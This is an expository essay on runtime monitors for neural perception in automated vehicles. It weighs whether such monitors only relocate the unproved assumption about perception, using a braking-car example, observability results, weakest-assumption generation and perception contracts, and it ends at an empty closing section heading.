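# Whether Perception Monitors Solve the Specification Problem or Only Move It

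## Neural perception, verified controllers and runtime monitors

Automated cars, drones and mobile robots usually rely on neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor data into an estimate of what is around them. The control software that acts on this estimate is often simple enough for engineers to prove it safe, assuming the estimate is accurate enough. They have no comparable proof that it is. A common remedy is a runtime monitor, a separate component that accepts or rejects the network's output while the vehicle is moving. Critics reply that the monitor needs an assumption of its own, which may be no better founded than the first.

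### From sensor to controller

The chain begins with a sensor such as a camera. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, divide the software behind the camera into pre-processing, which might remove noise from the image; the neural network; and post-processing, which for an object detector includes deleting weaker detections that overlap a stronger one. Together these form the perception component, which reduces millions of pixel values to a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the offset from the centre of the lane. The controller is the program that computes steering, throttle and brake from these numbers.

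Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole loop as one equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual state of the vehicle and its surroundings at step $t$, which engineers call the ground truth. The function $h$ is perception, including the sensor, $g$ is the controller, and $f$ is the physics that determines the next state. The letter $e$ stands for light, rain, fog and anything else in the environment that affects the sensor. It enters only through $h$ and causes much of the trouble, because a car at the same place and speed can get a different reading after dark. Miao and colleagues simulated a cruise-control system that used two published networks, one to detect vehicles and one to detect lanes. In one bad-weather scene, the first network did not detect the vehicle ahead at all. They collected 45 scenarios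 in which the system violated its safety requirement.

### Proving a controller safe

To prove a controller safe, an engineer models the vehicle's motion and the controller's rules, states the safety requirement, and proves that every possible run of the model meets it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues did this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). Their core argument is that a robot moving at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, so it must always keep more than that distance from the nearest obstacle.

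The running example is a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s², so by the same formula it needs 225/12 = 18.75 m to stop. Its controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 20.75 m and keeps braking until the car has stopped. The extra 2 m allows for perception error.

The proof is short. Assume that the reported distance is never more than 2 m too long, and that the car starts out more than 18.75 m away. By the time the true distance has shrunk to 18.75 m, the reported distance is at most 20.75 m, so the controller must already be braking or begin at that instant. The car then has at least the 18.75 m it needs. The 2 m figure is the error bound, the largest perception error under which the proof still holds. Constant errors of different sizes would play out like this:

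| Reported distance | True distance when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m too short | 22.75 m | stops 4 m before the obstacle |
| exact | 20.75 m | stops 2 m before it |
| 2 m too long | 18.75 m | stops just as it reaches it |
| 3 m too long | 17.75 m | hits it at about 3.5 m/s |
| infinite until 10 m away, then exact | 10 m | hits it at about 10.2 m/s |
| infinite throughout | never | hits it at 15 m/s |

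The infinite readings represent obstacles that the network misses, so one assumption covers both misjudging an obstacle and overlooking it. The assumption is also one-sided. The proof still holds if the network reports a phantom obstacle and the car brakes for nothing, although this may endanger a driver following close behind.

The example assumes that the car reacts without delay, a fresh reading is available at every instant, the car's speed is known exactly, the brakes always deliver 6 m/s² and the obstacle stays put. Mitsch and colleagues include a term for the time that may pass between control decisions. For a car holding its speed, this term is the speed multiplied by the delay. At ten readings per second it comes to 1.5 m, so the controller would have to brake at 22.25 m, but the reasoning would be the same. They also proved that a robot whose position is known only to within some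 distance $\Delta_p$ remains safe if the controller adds $\Delta_p$ to its margin. Their bound concerns the robot's own location rather than its distance from an obstacle, but it is added to the margin in the same way as the 2 m here.

Researchers test verification tools on much the same problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses an emergency-braking system by Cai, Fan and Bak in which the state is the car's speed and its distance from a stopped obstacle, and the car must stop before the distance reaches zero. A generative network replaces the camera and produces an image for each distance. The verification tool can analyze this network mathematically, but a proof covers only the images the network can generate. Images at the same distance differ only through four random numbers, each no larger than 0.01 in magnitude, and views of a real road vary more than these images do.

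All these results are conditional. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, a proof covers every execution of the model but cannot establish whether the model is realistic. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a highway controller avoids collisions on trips of any length, under stated assumptions about reaction time and braking force. The controller received the cars' positions and speeds directly rather than from a camera. They then compared their model with the simulator that came with the case study. In the supplied agent configuration, the "brake" command only lowered a car's target speed by one notch. A car at speed 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15, so the theorem, though still true, did not apply to that simulator.

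For systems with neural perception, the usual approach is to state the condition on perception explicitly. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) starts from an ideal system that reads the true values, then replaces those values with an approximate description of the perception component. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) say the typical approach is to obtain bounds on the perception error and verify the system under them. Miao and colleagues note that such bounds make it possible to use the standard tools of control theory. However, neural networks do not come with these bounds.

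### Why perception has no specification

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough that one can decide whether it was met. "The car must not hit the obstacle" qualifies, and so does the 2 m error bound, for anyone who knows the true distance. But nobody has a specification of the perception component in terms of its input, which would be a rule that gives the right output for any array of pixels. For a program that sorts a list, the equivalent one-line rule is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order.

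Pedestrians are the usual example. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" would come closer to what the engineers intend. The broader word also covers somebody in a wheelchair or sitting on the kerb. But even a perfect definition would not specify which of the astronomically many possible images contain a pedestrian. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), developers turned to machine learning partly because this difficulty prevented them from programming from a specification, so they trained from examples instead.

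Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) report in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification of a vision component and the network as its implementation. The data is a poor substitute for the missing specification because it covers only the cases in the training set, while a real specification can cover infinitely many. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adds that agreement with the training set verifies little, since training is designed to produce that agreement.

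Controllers are easier to specify than perception components. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that the desired properties of a controller typically have a precise mathematical form. For perception, it offers the intuitive requirement that the component detect "all and only the elements that impact control decisions", but acknowledges that neither this requirement nor the training data behind it is mathematically precise.

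### What a monitor does

Monitoring is much older than neural perception. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, describe runtime verification as analyzing execution traces, the records of what a system did as it ran, against formal specifications. Engineers start with the specification, generate a monitor from it, and run that monitor on the trace.

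Prebet and colleagues give a simple example. A car must keep its position $p$ above zero, and its controller chooses a velocity $v$ at least once every $T$ seconds. At worst, the car keeps that velocity for the full $T$ seconds and ends up at $p + Tv$, so the monitor accepts a command only if $p + Tv > 0$. With the car at 10 m and $T$ at half a second, the monitor accepts a velocity of −15 m/s, which leaves the car at 2.5 m, and rejects −25 m/s, which would put it at −2.5 m. The check does not depend on how the controller chose $v$, so the controller can be a neural network. Their method derives the inequality from the verified model by proof, so the safety guarantee carries over to any command that passes.

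The check works because the monitor can read every quantity in it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give a similar example from industry in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, where a mobile robot compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. They add that traditional monitors often rely on the state estimate without checking it. A perception monitor has to check that estimate, usually without a true value to compare it with. It may instead examine the network's inputs, internal layers or outputs. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) sort the methods they survey into these three groups in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*.

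A rejection is useful only if the vehicle has something safe to do next. In Prebet and colleagues' scheme, a fallback controller overrides the rejected command. A fallback is harder to provide for perception because, as Ferreira and colleagues note, it is often difficult to design even a simple controller that works without the network's estimate. The default responses are therefore to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. The rejection must also come early enough for the response to work. In the running example, if the monitor rejects the reading when the obstacle is 40 m away, the car stops with more than 20 m to spare, but a rejection at 12 m comes too late to prevent a collision.

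A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects a perception output that was good enough, and it misses an error when it accepts one that was not. Both definitions depend on what counts as good enough. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network that estimates a quantity will always be off by some amount, so somebody has to choose a threshold. In the braking example, the proof supplies one. If the network reports 30 m and the truth is 27 m, accepting the reading is a missed error. If it reports 25 m and the truth is 40 m, rejecting the reading is a false alarm by the proof's standard, even though the reading is off by 15 m.

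Either mistake is easy to eliminate alone. A monitor that rejects every input misses no errors, for example, but it also prevents the car from driving. A common way to score a monitor is to set its threshold so that it accepts 95% of valid inputs, then measure the share of invalid inputs it catches. At ten readings per second, rejecting the other 5% of valid inputs would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, which is far too often if each one triggers the brakes.

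### Operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that was not drawn from the distribution of the training data. An input can be OOD and still fall within the ODD. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The system's developers left images of heavy snowfall out of the training data because such weather lies outside the ODD, but their data requirements also mention OOD objects of types that may well appear within the ODD.

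An OOD input does not always lead to an error, and errors also occur on familiar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues use the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training data had no category for dogs. The network cannot label the dog correctly, but a car that brakes for any obstacle only needs to know the dog's distance. They also report that the best image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark misclassified about 9% of test images assumed to come from the same distribution as the training data.

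In their tutorial on monitoring, Cheng and colleagues observe that engineers often formalise the ODD of a complex autonomous system incompletely and leave the rest implicit in the data they happened to collect. Whether the car is operating where it should then becomes, in practice, a question about the data set.

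## The argument that a monitor inherits the specification problem

With no specification of the perception component to check against, critics argue, a monitor cannot remove the unproved claim about perception and only moves it. The argument has six steps:

1. The controller's safety proof holds only while the perception error stays within the error bound. For the braking car, the reported distance must never be more than 2 m too long.
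2. Checking this directly means comparing the reported distance with the true one.
3. The true distance is unavailable while the car is driving.
4. The monitor must therefore either estimate the true distance itself or measure a substitute, such as how closely the image resembles the training data.
5. An estimate has errors of its own, so it needs its own error bound. A substitute needs a claim that links it to the error, for example that the network reads familiar images correctly.
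6. Either way, the car's safety still depends on a claim about perception that nobody has proved.

Perception differs from most of what engineers monitor because the truth is unavailable. Cheng and colleagues point out that, without it, a monitor cannot directly detect a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class or a wrong size, the errors they list for an object detector. This step is hard to dispute, because a car that had the true distance would pass it to the controller and would not need the network.

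However, the truth is missing only at run time. Engineers can record it in advance, for instance by measuring distances on a test track. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses recordings that pair each sequence of observations with the true states to train and calibrate a monitor that will later receive only observations. The monitor is meant to give a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the margin by which the system meets a requirement. This bound is useful on the road only if the road resembles the recordings, which is a claim of the sort described in step 5.

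A substitute such as familiarity also has to be defined, and Cheng and colleagues remark that machine learning defines "out-of-distribution" ambiguously. Writing the monitor's rule in terms of simpler signals often fails to avoid the problem, as Ferreira and colleagues show with an emergency-braking system. The system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A laser measures distance well but cannot tell the two apart, and stopping for everything it detects would make the system far too cautious. Raw pixel values give no usable rule for avoiding a collision. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitor should watch the network itself, which means relying on a substitute again.

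### The regress

Suppose the monitor does estimate the distance itself, using a second sensor. Let $d$ be the true distance, $\hat d_1$ the network's reading and $\hat d_2$ the second sensor's reading. The monitor accepts the network's reading if it exceeds the second one by no more than a tolerance $\tau$. If the second reading is never more than $b_2$ too long, then every accepted reading satisfies

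$$\hat d_1 - d = (\hat d_1 - \hat d_2) + (\hat d_2 - d) \le \tau + b_2$$

The braking proof allows 2 m in total, so with a tolerance of 1.5 m, $b_2$ can be at most 0.5 m. An engineer who could not establish a 2 m bound for the network must now establish a 0.5 m bound for something else.

A third sensor could check the second, but the tolerances add up, so the third sensor's bound and both tolerances would have to fit within the same 2 m. A tolerance cannot be negative, because the monitor would then reject readings even when every sensor was exactly right. Each new sensor therefore needs a bound at least as tight as the one before it. The regress ends only if it reaches something that conventional engineering can assure, such as a simple last-resort brake.

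Adding terms to a specification can start the same regress. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a robot gripper. To state a rule about "dropping" an object, engineers may have to extend the existing perception modules or add new ones that recognize dropping. The new modules can be wrong too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is valid only if the representations that turn physical and neural states into observable events are correct.

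### Scenes that look alike

The six steps are informal, but *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) proves a theorem that makes their core exact. The paper is about AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks. In its main example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent has the evidence it needs to mark her draft as ready, but Oma then edits the draft and nothing records the edit. A monitor that cannot observe the edit must treat the old and new drafts alike.

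The theorem does not depend on passports or agents. Alglave and Cousot identify its central condition as the counterpart of observability in supervisory control, a theory of controllers that can observe only some of a system's events. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) likewise treat uncertainty as a central theme of the field, because a monitor typically observes only part of a system and may have to return an inconclusive verdict.

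The theorem starts from a set $R$ of possible worlds. For the car, a world is a complete scene, including the true distance, the light and the weather. Each world $w$ produces an observation $\text{obs}(w)$, here the camera image. A world is acceptable if accepting the network's reading there would be right, which for the braking car means that the reading is at most 2 m too long. A monitor is sound if it never accepts in an unacceptable world. The derivation is then short:

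- The monitor receives only the image, so it must make the same decision in any two worlds that produce the same image.
- If even one of the worlds behind an image is unacceptable, a sound monitor has to reject that image.
- If all of them are acceptable, accepting the image is sound. A monitor that accepts exactly these images is therefore sound, and no sound monitor accepts more.
- This monitor accepts every acceptable world only if no acceptable world shares an image with an unacceptable one. Where two such worlds do share an image, no monitor can get both right.

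In two hypothetical night scenes, the camera detects only a pair of tail lights at its own height. In the first, the lights are 1.02 m apart on a stationary vehicle 17 m away. In the second, they are 1.5 m apart on a stationary vehicle 25 m away. The ratio of width to distance is 0.06 in both, so if the lights also appear equally bright, the images are identical. The network would then give the same distance reading for both, say 25 m.

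In the scene with the vehicle at 25 m, the reading is exact and the monitor should accept it. In the scene with the vehicle at 17 m, the reading is 8 m too long and the monitor should reject it. The car needs 18.75 m to stop, so even under full braking it would hit the vehicle at about 4.6 m/s. The monitor can either accept in both scenes and miss the error, or reject in both and raise a false alarm. A larger network inside the monitor would not help, because the theorem covers every function of the image. A rejection shows only that the image is consistent with a world in which the reading would be wrong.

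The network could escape this bind by being pessimistic. Because the error bound is one-sided, the most permissive sound monitor for the braking car accepts an image $o$ exactly when

$$\hat d(o) - 2 \le \min\{\, d(w) : w \in R,\ \text{obs}(w) = o \,\}$$

where $\hat d(o)$ is the network's reading for the image and $d(w)$ is the true distance in world $w$. The shortest distance compatible with the tail lights is 17 m, so the monitor could accept any reading up to 19 m in both scenes. The price is that the car would brake for the vehicle at 25 m, more than 4 m earlier than the controller requires.

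More observations can also help. Alglave and Cousot prove that a set of information sources is sufficient exactly when every pair of worlds that call for opposite decisions differs in at least one source. For Oma's passport, the missing source is a service that reports edits, and for the car it might be the next camera frame. At 15 m/s, the gap between the lights grows by nearly 10% in a tenth of a second if the vehicle is 17 m away, but by only about 6% if it is 25 m away. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder. Even when the worlds and observations form a finite table, deciding whether a given number of sources is enough is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

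### Who supplies the possible worlds

The second frame separates the two scenes only because both vehicles are stationary. If the vehicle at 17 m instead rolls forward at 4.8 m/s, the car closes on it at 10.2 m/s, and the ratio between the two distances stays at 0.68 from frame to frame. The images then match for as long as both vehicles keep their speeds. Two frames are therefore enough only if the set of possible worlds excludes slowly moving vehicles with narrow lights.

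Somebody has to supply that set. Alglave and Cousot leave this to the application. Their method takes the domain knowledge and the policy as inputs and does not verify them. In Oma's case the set contains two worlds. For a road, the designers would have to pair every scene that might occur with the image it would produce. This amounts to writing down the perception function $h$ for every state of the world and every condition of the environment. They could then compute the shortest distance compatible with any image, and the controller could use that distance instead of the network's reading. Building the ideal monitor would therefore require solving the perception problem first, as the critics suspected.

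Mistakes in the set have different effects. Alglave and Cousot show that adding worlds can only remove acceptances, so a set that is too large still gives a sound monitor, though it may be a useless one. If the set includes a world where a life-size photograph of an empty road is stretched across the lane, the monitor can no longer accept a picture of an empty road.

A set that is too small is dangerous because an omitted world may be unacceptable. The most permissive monitor in the theorem even accepts an image that no listed world produces, because no listed world rules it out. The designers can make the monitor reject such images, which makes no practical difference if the list is complete. This check for unfamiliar inputs will catch an omitted scene that produces a new image, but it will pass an omitted scene that looks like a listed one, such as the rolling vehicle.

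### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Alglave and Cousot's condition concerns information, but even when an image contains enough information to settle the matter, extracting it may require a large neural network. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) base their argument in *Certified Control* on this difficulty of extraction.

The argument begins with an approach that works well in aviation. The Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The simpler controller belongs to the trusted base, the part of the system that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. But this arrangement assumes that control is the hardest part to get right. In an automated car, perception is harder, and sensor data is usually converted into controller inputs outside the safety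 controller. The perception network that does this conversion then also belongs to the trusted base.

Jackson and colleagues were at first attracted to giving the monitor a simplified perception system of its own, but concluded that this was not viable. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when the proposed action is a real safety risk), and sensitive (keeping the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions). Verifiability is a severe requirement. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years.

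Their example is a monitor that looks for obstacles with a lidar, a scanner that measures distance by reflected laser light. In snowfall, some of the light reflects off the flakes. If the monitor filters out snow by ignoring anything that covers less than 10% of the scanner's points, it will also miss a motorcycle below that threshold. If the designers lower the threshold enough to detect the motorcycle, snow alone may trigger the brakes on an empty road. An algorithm that distinguishes flakes from obstacles could avoid both failures, but it would make the monitor more complex and probably impossible to verify.

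Existing systems illustrate the trade-off. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect a car that is dangerously close, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision, so Jackson and colleagues do not count it as sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and manoeuvres, uses the car's full perception system. It can be both tolerant and sensitive, but the perception it relies on is too complex to verify.

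The claim that these properties conflict is an engineering judgement, not a theorem. Jackson and colleagues write only that achieving tolerance and sensitivity together "seems inevitably" to require complex perception. Better verification tools might weaken the conflict by handling larger networks, though they would still need a specification to verify the network against. Jackson and colleagues also say that a monitor lacking one of the properties can be useful, even if it is not enough to ensure safety. Their design avoids a second perception system by having the main system supply evidence for the monitor to check.

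### What practitioners report

Before these arguments appeared, safety engineers had noticed that monitors move the problem. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe monitors as a form of run-time certification that shifts the assurance challenge from design and development to operation, citing a 2008 paper by John Rushby for the idea. They still recommend considering monitors as a way to reduce the trust needed in machine-learning components. Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), in *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, summarize a similar view from a 2016 analysis by Koopman and Wagner, that monitoring a machine-learned component focuses most of the validation problem on the monitor.

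Interviews suggest that companies face this problem in practice. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports ten interviews covering five companies, in fields including cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras. Five interviewees had difficulty defining the metrics a monitor should check, and were especially unsure how a network's confidence score relates to the correctness of its output. One, a developer of sensor and perception systems, complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead" and said that safety should come from the two combined.

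The interviewees had similar trouble with the training data, on which any measure of familiarity depends. One pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road does not specify what properties the road should have. Others asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow, and what "varying weather conditions" meant. If a company cannot answer these questions about its data set, a monitor that accepts whatever resembles the data has no clear specification either.

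The master's thesis by Malleswaran and Dinakaran, who also co-authored the paper by Heyn and colleagues, appears to describe the same ten interviews, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The thesis adds that the interviewees disagreed about what runtime monitoring was for. Some wanted it to check whether the assumed sensor noise was realistic or to find critical cases, while another saw it mainly as a way to gather training data. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people, again at five companies. They found difficulties with specifying edge cases and detecting when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

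These are small samples, and Heyn and colleagues had to rely on company contacts to suggest interviewees. Some of the obstacles are also unrelated to the argument. One interviewee could not inspect a network's inner workings because the supplier would not disclose them, which a different contract would solve. The interviews show that these teams found it hard to specify a monitor, but not that a monitor must be as hard to specify as the network.

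### How much the argument proves

The six steps show that some unproved claim about perception remains, but not that it is the same claim as before or one of the same size. Every safety argument about a physical machine contains unproved claims. The braking proof, for example, also assumes that the brakes deliver 6 m/s². Few engineers would abandon the proof for that reason, because they can state this assumption exactly and test it on a wet road with worn tyres.

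For the braking car, the original assumption was that the network's reading is never more than 2 m too long. With a monitor, this has to hold only for the readings the monitor accepts. The old assumption implies the new one, but not the reverse. So, for accepted readings, a monitor can never make the assumption stronger. In the worst case, the monitor accepts everything and the assumption is unchanged.

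This also somewhat weakens the regress argument. With the second sensor and a tolerance of 1.5 m, the monitor misses an error only if the network's reading is more than 2 m too long and the second sensor's reading is more than 0.5 m too long at the same moment. Safety requires only that these two errors never occur together. Proving that the second sensor is always accurate to within 0.5 m would be sufficient but not necessary.

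However, the monitor adds the assumption that the car can respond safely and in time to every rejection. A logically weaker assumption may also be no more likely to hold in practice. For example, if fog makes both sensors overestimate the distance, the second sensor adds little protection in fog.

The useful comparison is therefore between the assumption that a monitor replaces and the remaining assumption, which is whatever people must still believe without proof once the monitor is in place. Bloomfield and colleagues pose a question of this kind when they ask whether a monitor is feasible, meaning whether engineers can identify a safe and effective region of operation and describe it in terms they can assure more readily than the machine-learning component itself. Three more specific questions apply to any monitor.

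Whether the remaining assumption is easier to state depends on the monitor. "The two readings are never too long by these amounts at the same moment" is exact, but "the network reads familiar images correctly" is inexact until somebody chooses a measure of familiarity and a threshold.

An assumption about a simple rangefinder's error may be easier to test than one about a network's error. Engineers can use recorded distances to count how often either assumption fails, but the amount of data they need may differ greatly. The rangefinder's error may depend on a few conditions that a laboratory can vary one at a time, whereas the network's error can depend on anything in the image.

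A monitor can weaken the assumption that a safety case makes about perception, so that it rules out fewer of the ways perception could fail. If the monitor catches nine in ten of the network's dangerous errors, and the car responds safely to every rejection, the safety case only has to assume that the remaining tenth will not occur.

A monitor can catch one kind of perception error and miss another. Suppose it rejects any reading that implies an impossible jump in distance. At a closing speed of 15 m/s and ten readings per second, the distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 1.5 m between readings. This rule is easy to state and test. But a network that overlooks the obstacle in every frame produces no jump, so anyone relying on the monitor has to assume that this failure won't happen.

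## Deriving what a monitor must check from the controller's proof

The critics are right that nobody can specify perception, but one reply is that engineers don't need a full specification. A network can mistake a van for a lorry, or misjudge the distance to a far-off bridge, without causing an accident. Engineers only need to rule out the errors that could make the controller act unsafely, and they can work out which errors those are from the controller's proof.

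### The errors that matter to the braking car

The proof for the braking car assumed that the reported distance is never more than 2 m too long, which is stricter than necessary. If the network reports an obstacle at 80 m as 95 m away, the error has no effect because the controller would not brake at either distance. An underestimate only makes the car brake sooner. Once the car starts braking, it continues until it stops, so later readings have no effect.

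That leaves one condition. By the time the obstacle is 18.75 m away, the network must have reported 20.75 m or less at least once. A slightly stricter version applies to each reading separately:

$$d \le 18.75 \;\Rightarrow\; \hat d \le 20.75$$

Here $d$ is the true distance and $\hat d$ is the reported distance. The 2 m bound implies this condition, but not vice versa, so the new assumption is weaker. It is also short and exact, with no mention of pixels or weather. But it still contains $d$, which the car cannot observe.

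### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such conditions automatically. They split the system in two. One part, $M_1$, contains the controller and a model of how the vehicle moves. The other contains the sensor and the network. The weakest assumption $A_w$ is the condition that any perception component $N$ must meet, and need only meet, for the whole system to satisfy the safety property $P$:

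$$M_1 \parallel N \models P \iff N \models A_w$$

The symbol $\parallel$ means that the two parts run together, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The algorithm never examines the network:

1. Model the controller and vehicle as a finite set of states, and mark the unsafe ones.
2. Let the network's estimate take any value at every step, as if perception could be arbitrarily wrong.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state that leads to one before the next estimate can prevent it.
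4. Forbid each estimate that leads to a marked state. The sequences that remain make up the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this to an experimental system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The coarsest model divides position and heading into three bands each, so the network has nine possible outputs.

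When the plane is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the only safe command is a left turn, and the controller turns left for three of the nine estimates. The network may therefore wrongly report that the plane is near the centre line or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both. Engineers can test this rule on any image with a recorded position, and it is more lenient than requiring the correct answer. The project's industrial partner was using such rules to help set requirements for the network.

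### A monitor that uses only the network's outputs

The rule for the plane on the right refers to its true position, so a monitor on board cannot check it directly. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also compute a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so a monitor can check it exactly. This version is also small. The coarsest model, with 99 states, gave an assumption with 7 states, and a model with 92,709 states gave one with 301.

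The monitor can guarantee safety from the estimates alone, even though they can be arbitrarily wrong, because the model has a single starting state and each command has exactly one outcome. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can track the plane by dead reckoning, calculating its position from its starting point and its movements since. The small monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of true position and heading that the plane can safely reach in the model.

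The remaining assumption is that the plane starts where the model places it and moves as the model predicts. An assumption about motion is easier to state and test than one about images, but this one is plainly false in the coarsest model. That model treats a plane as straight if it points within about 11.7 degrees of straight ahead, and keeps it in the same position band for as long as it stays within that range. A real plane pointing 10 degrees off would drift 2.7 m sideways within 16 m of travel.

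A finer model would reduce this error, and a model that allowed several outcomes for each command could cover the rest. The monitor would then have to reject any estimate that would be unsafe in at least one of the possible positions. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an output-only assumption can be empty, meaning that no sequence of estimates is acceptable.

The braking car shows how little such a monitor may be able to do. If the obstacle is known to be 100 m away at the start and the car holds 15 m/s, the monitor only needs to track time. It can accept any readings for 5.4 seconds, by which time the car must be braking. If the obstacle might be anywhere beyond 18.75 m at the start, the only safe rule is to brake immediately.

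The taxiing monitor is also likely to abort a long run. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model of the system. The monitored plane never became unsafe in this model. But the run is aborted whenever the monitor rejects an estimate, and the probability of this happening at some point approached 1 as the run got longer, although more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

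### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption describes what the vehicle needs, whether or not any real network can provide it. A research group led by Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois combines this need with data on a particular network. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted readings and must meet two conditions:

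- **Conformance:** in every environment that the contract covers, the network's actual reading in state $x$ lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe if the controller receives any reading from $M(x)$ in each state $x$.

For the braking car, a correct contract could permit any reading when the obstacle is more than 18.75 m away, and readings up to 20.75 m otherwise. Finding out whether a network conforms to it requires measurement. A contract that permits more readings is easier for a network to meet but harder to prove correct.

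Li and colleagues learn the sets from images with known true states, then compute every state that the vehicle could reach. If any are unsafe, the algorithm divides up the starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which perception is poor, and tries again. They tested this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, varying the brightness and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a range of lighting for which it could prove the landing safe, provided that the network conformed to the learned sets.

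The network conformed to the contract on 92.4% of samples, but the proof requires 100%. In 30 simulated landings within the approved range, 410 of about 30,000 readings broke the contract, or roughly 14 per landing, yet all 30 landings were safe. Of 10 simulations outside the range, 8 violated the requirement. The contract separates good conditions from bad ones, but the proof does not fully explain the safe landings. Thirty safe landings also cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of nearly 10%.

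The approved range is useful because an aircraft could check it without knowing its true position. A light meter would measure the brightness, and the time, location and heading would give the sun's angle. The algorithm found a region of moderate brightness where glare prevented the network from detecting the runway's key points. Anyone relying on this check must assume that brightness and sun angle account for the important errors, rather than something else such as a dirty lens. Li and colleagues limit their guarantees to cases where the distribution of conditions stays the same after deployment.

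### Statistical versions of the contract

Since no one can show that a network always conforms, several newer methods aim to show that it conforms with a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns recorded errors into a bound on the next one. In the simplest version, an engineer collects 99 errors and sorts them by size. With a probability of at least 95%, the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest. This holds if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

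Geng and colleagues extend the technique to whole journeys and compute separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because perception errors depend on the vehicle's state. Images may blur at high speed, for instance. Separate bounds suit the braking car, which can tolerate a loose bound at 80 m but needs a tight one near 20 m. In two case studies, a car climbing a hill and a small racing car, the method predicted much narrower ranges of possible motion than bounds that varied only with time. It still needs recordings that include the true states, and future journeys must resemble the recorded ones.

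Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts also provide no measure of safety once perception breaks them. They instead estimate how likely each perception output is in each state, separately for each type of environment. The separation matters because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. From these separate estimates, they can bound the probability of failure even when the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown. However, an expert still has to list the environments and supply representative images of each.

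### Using a contract without the true state

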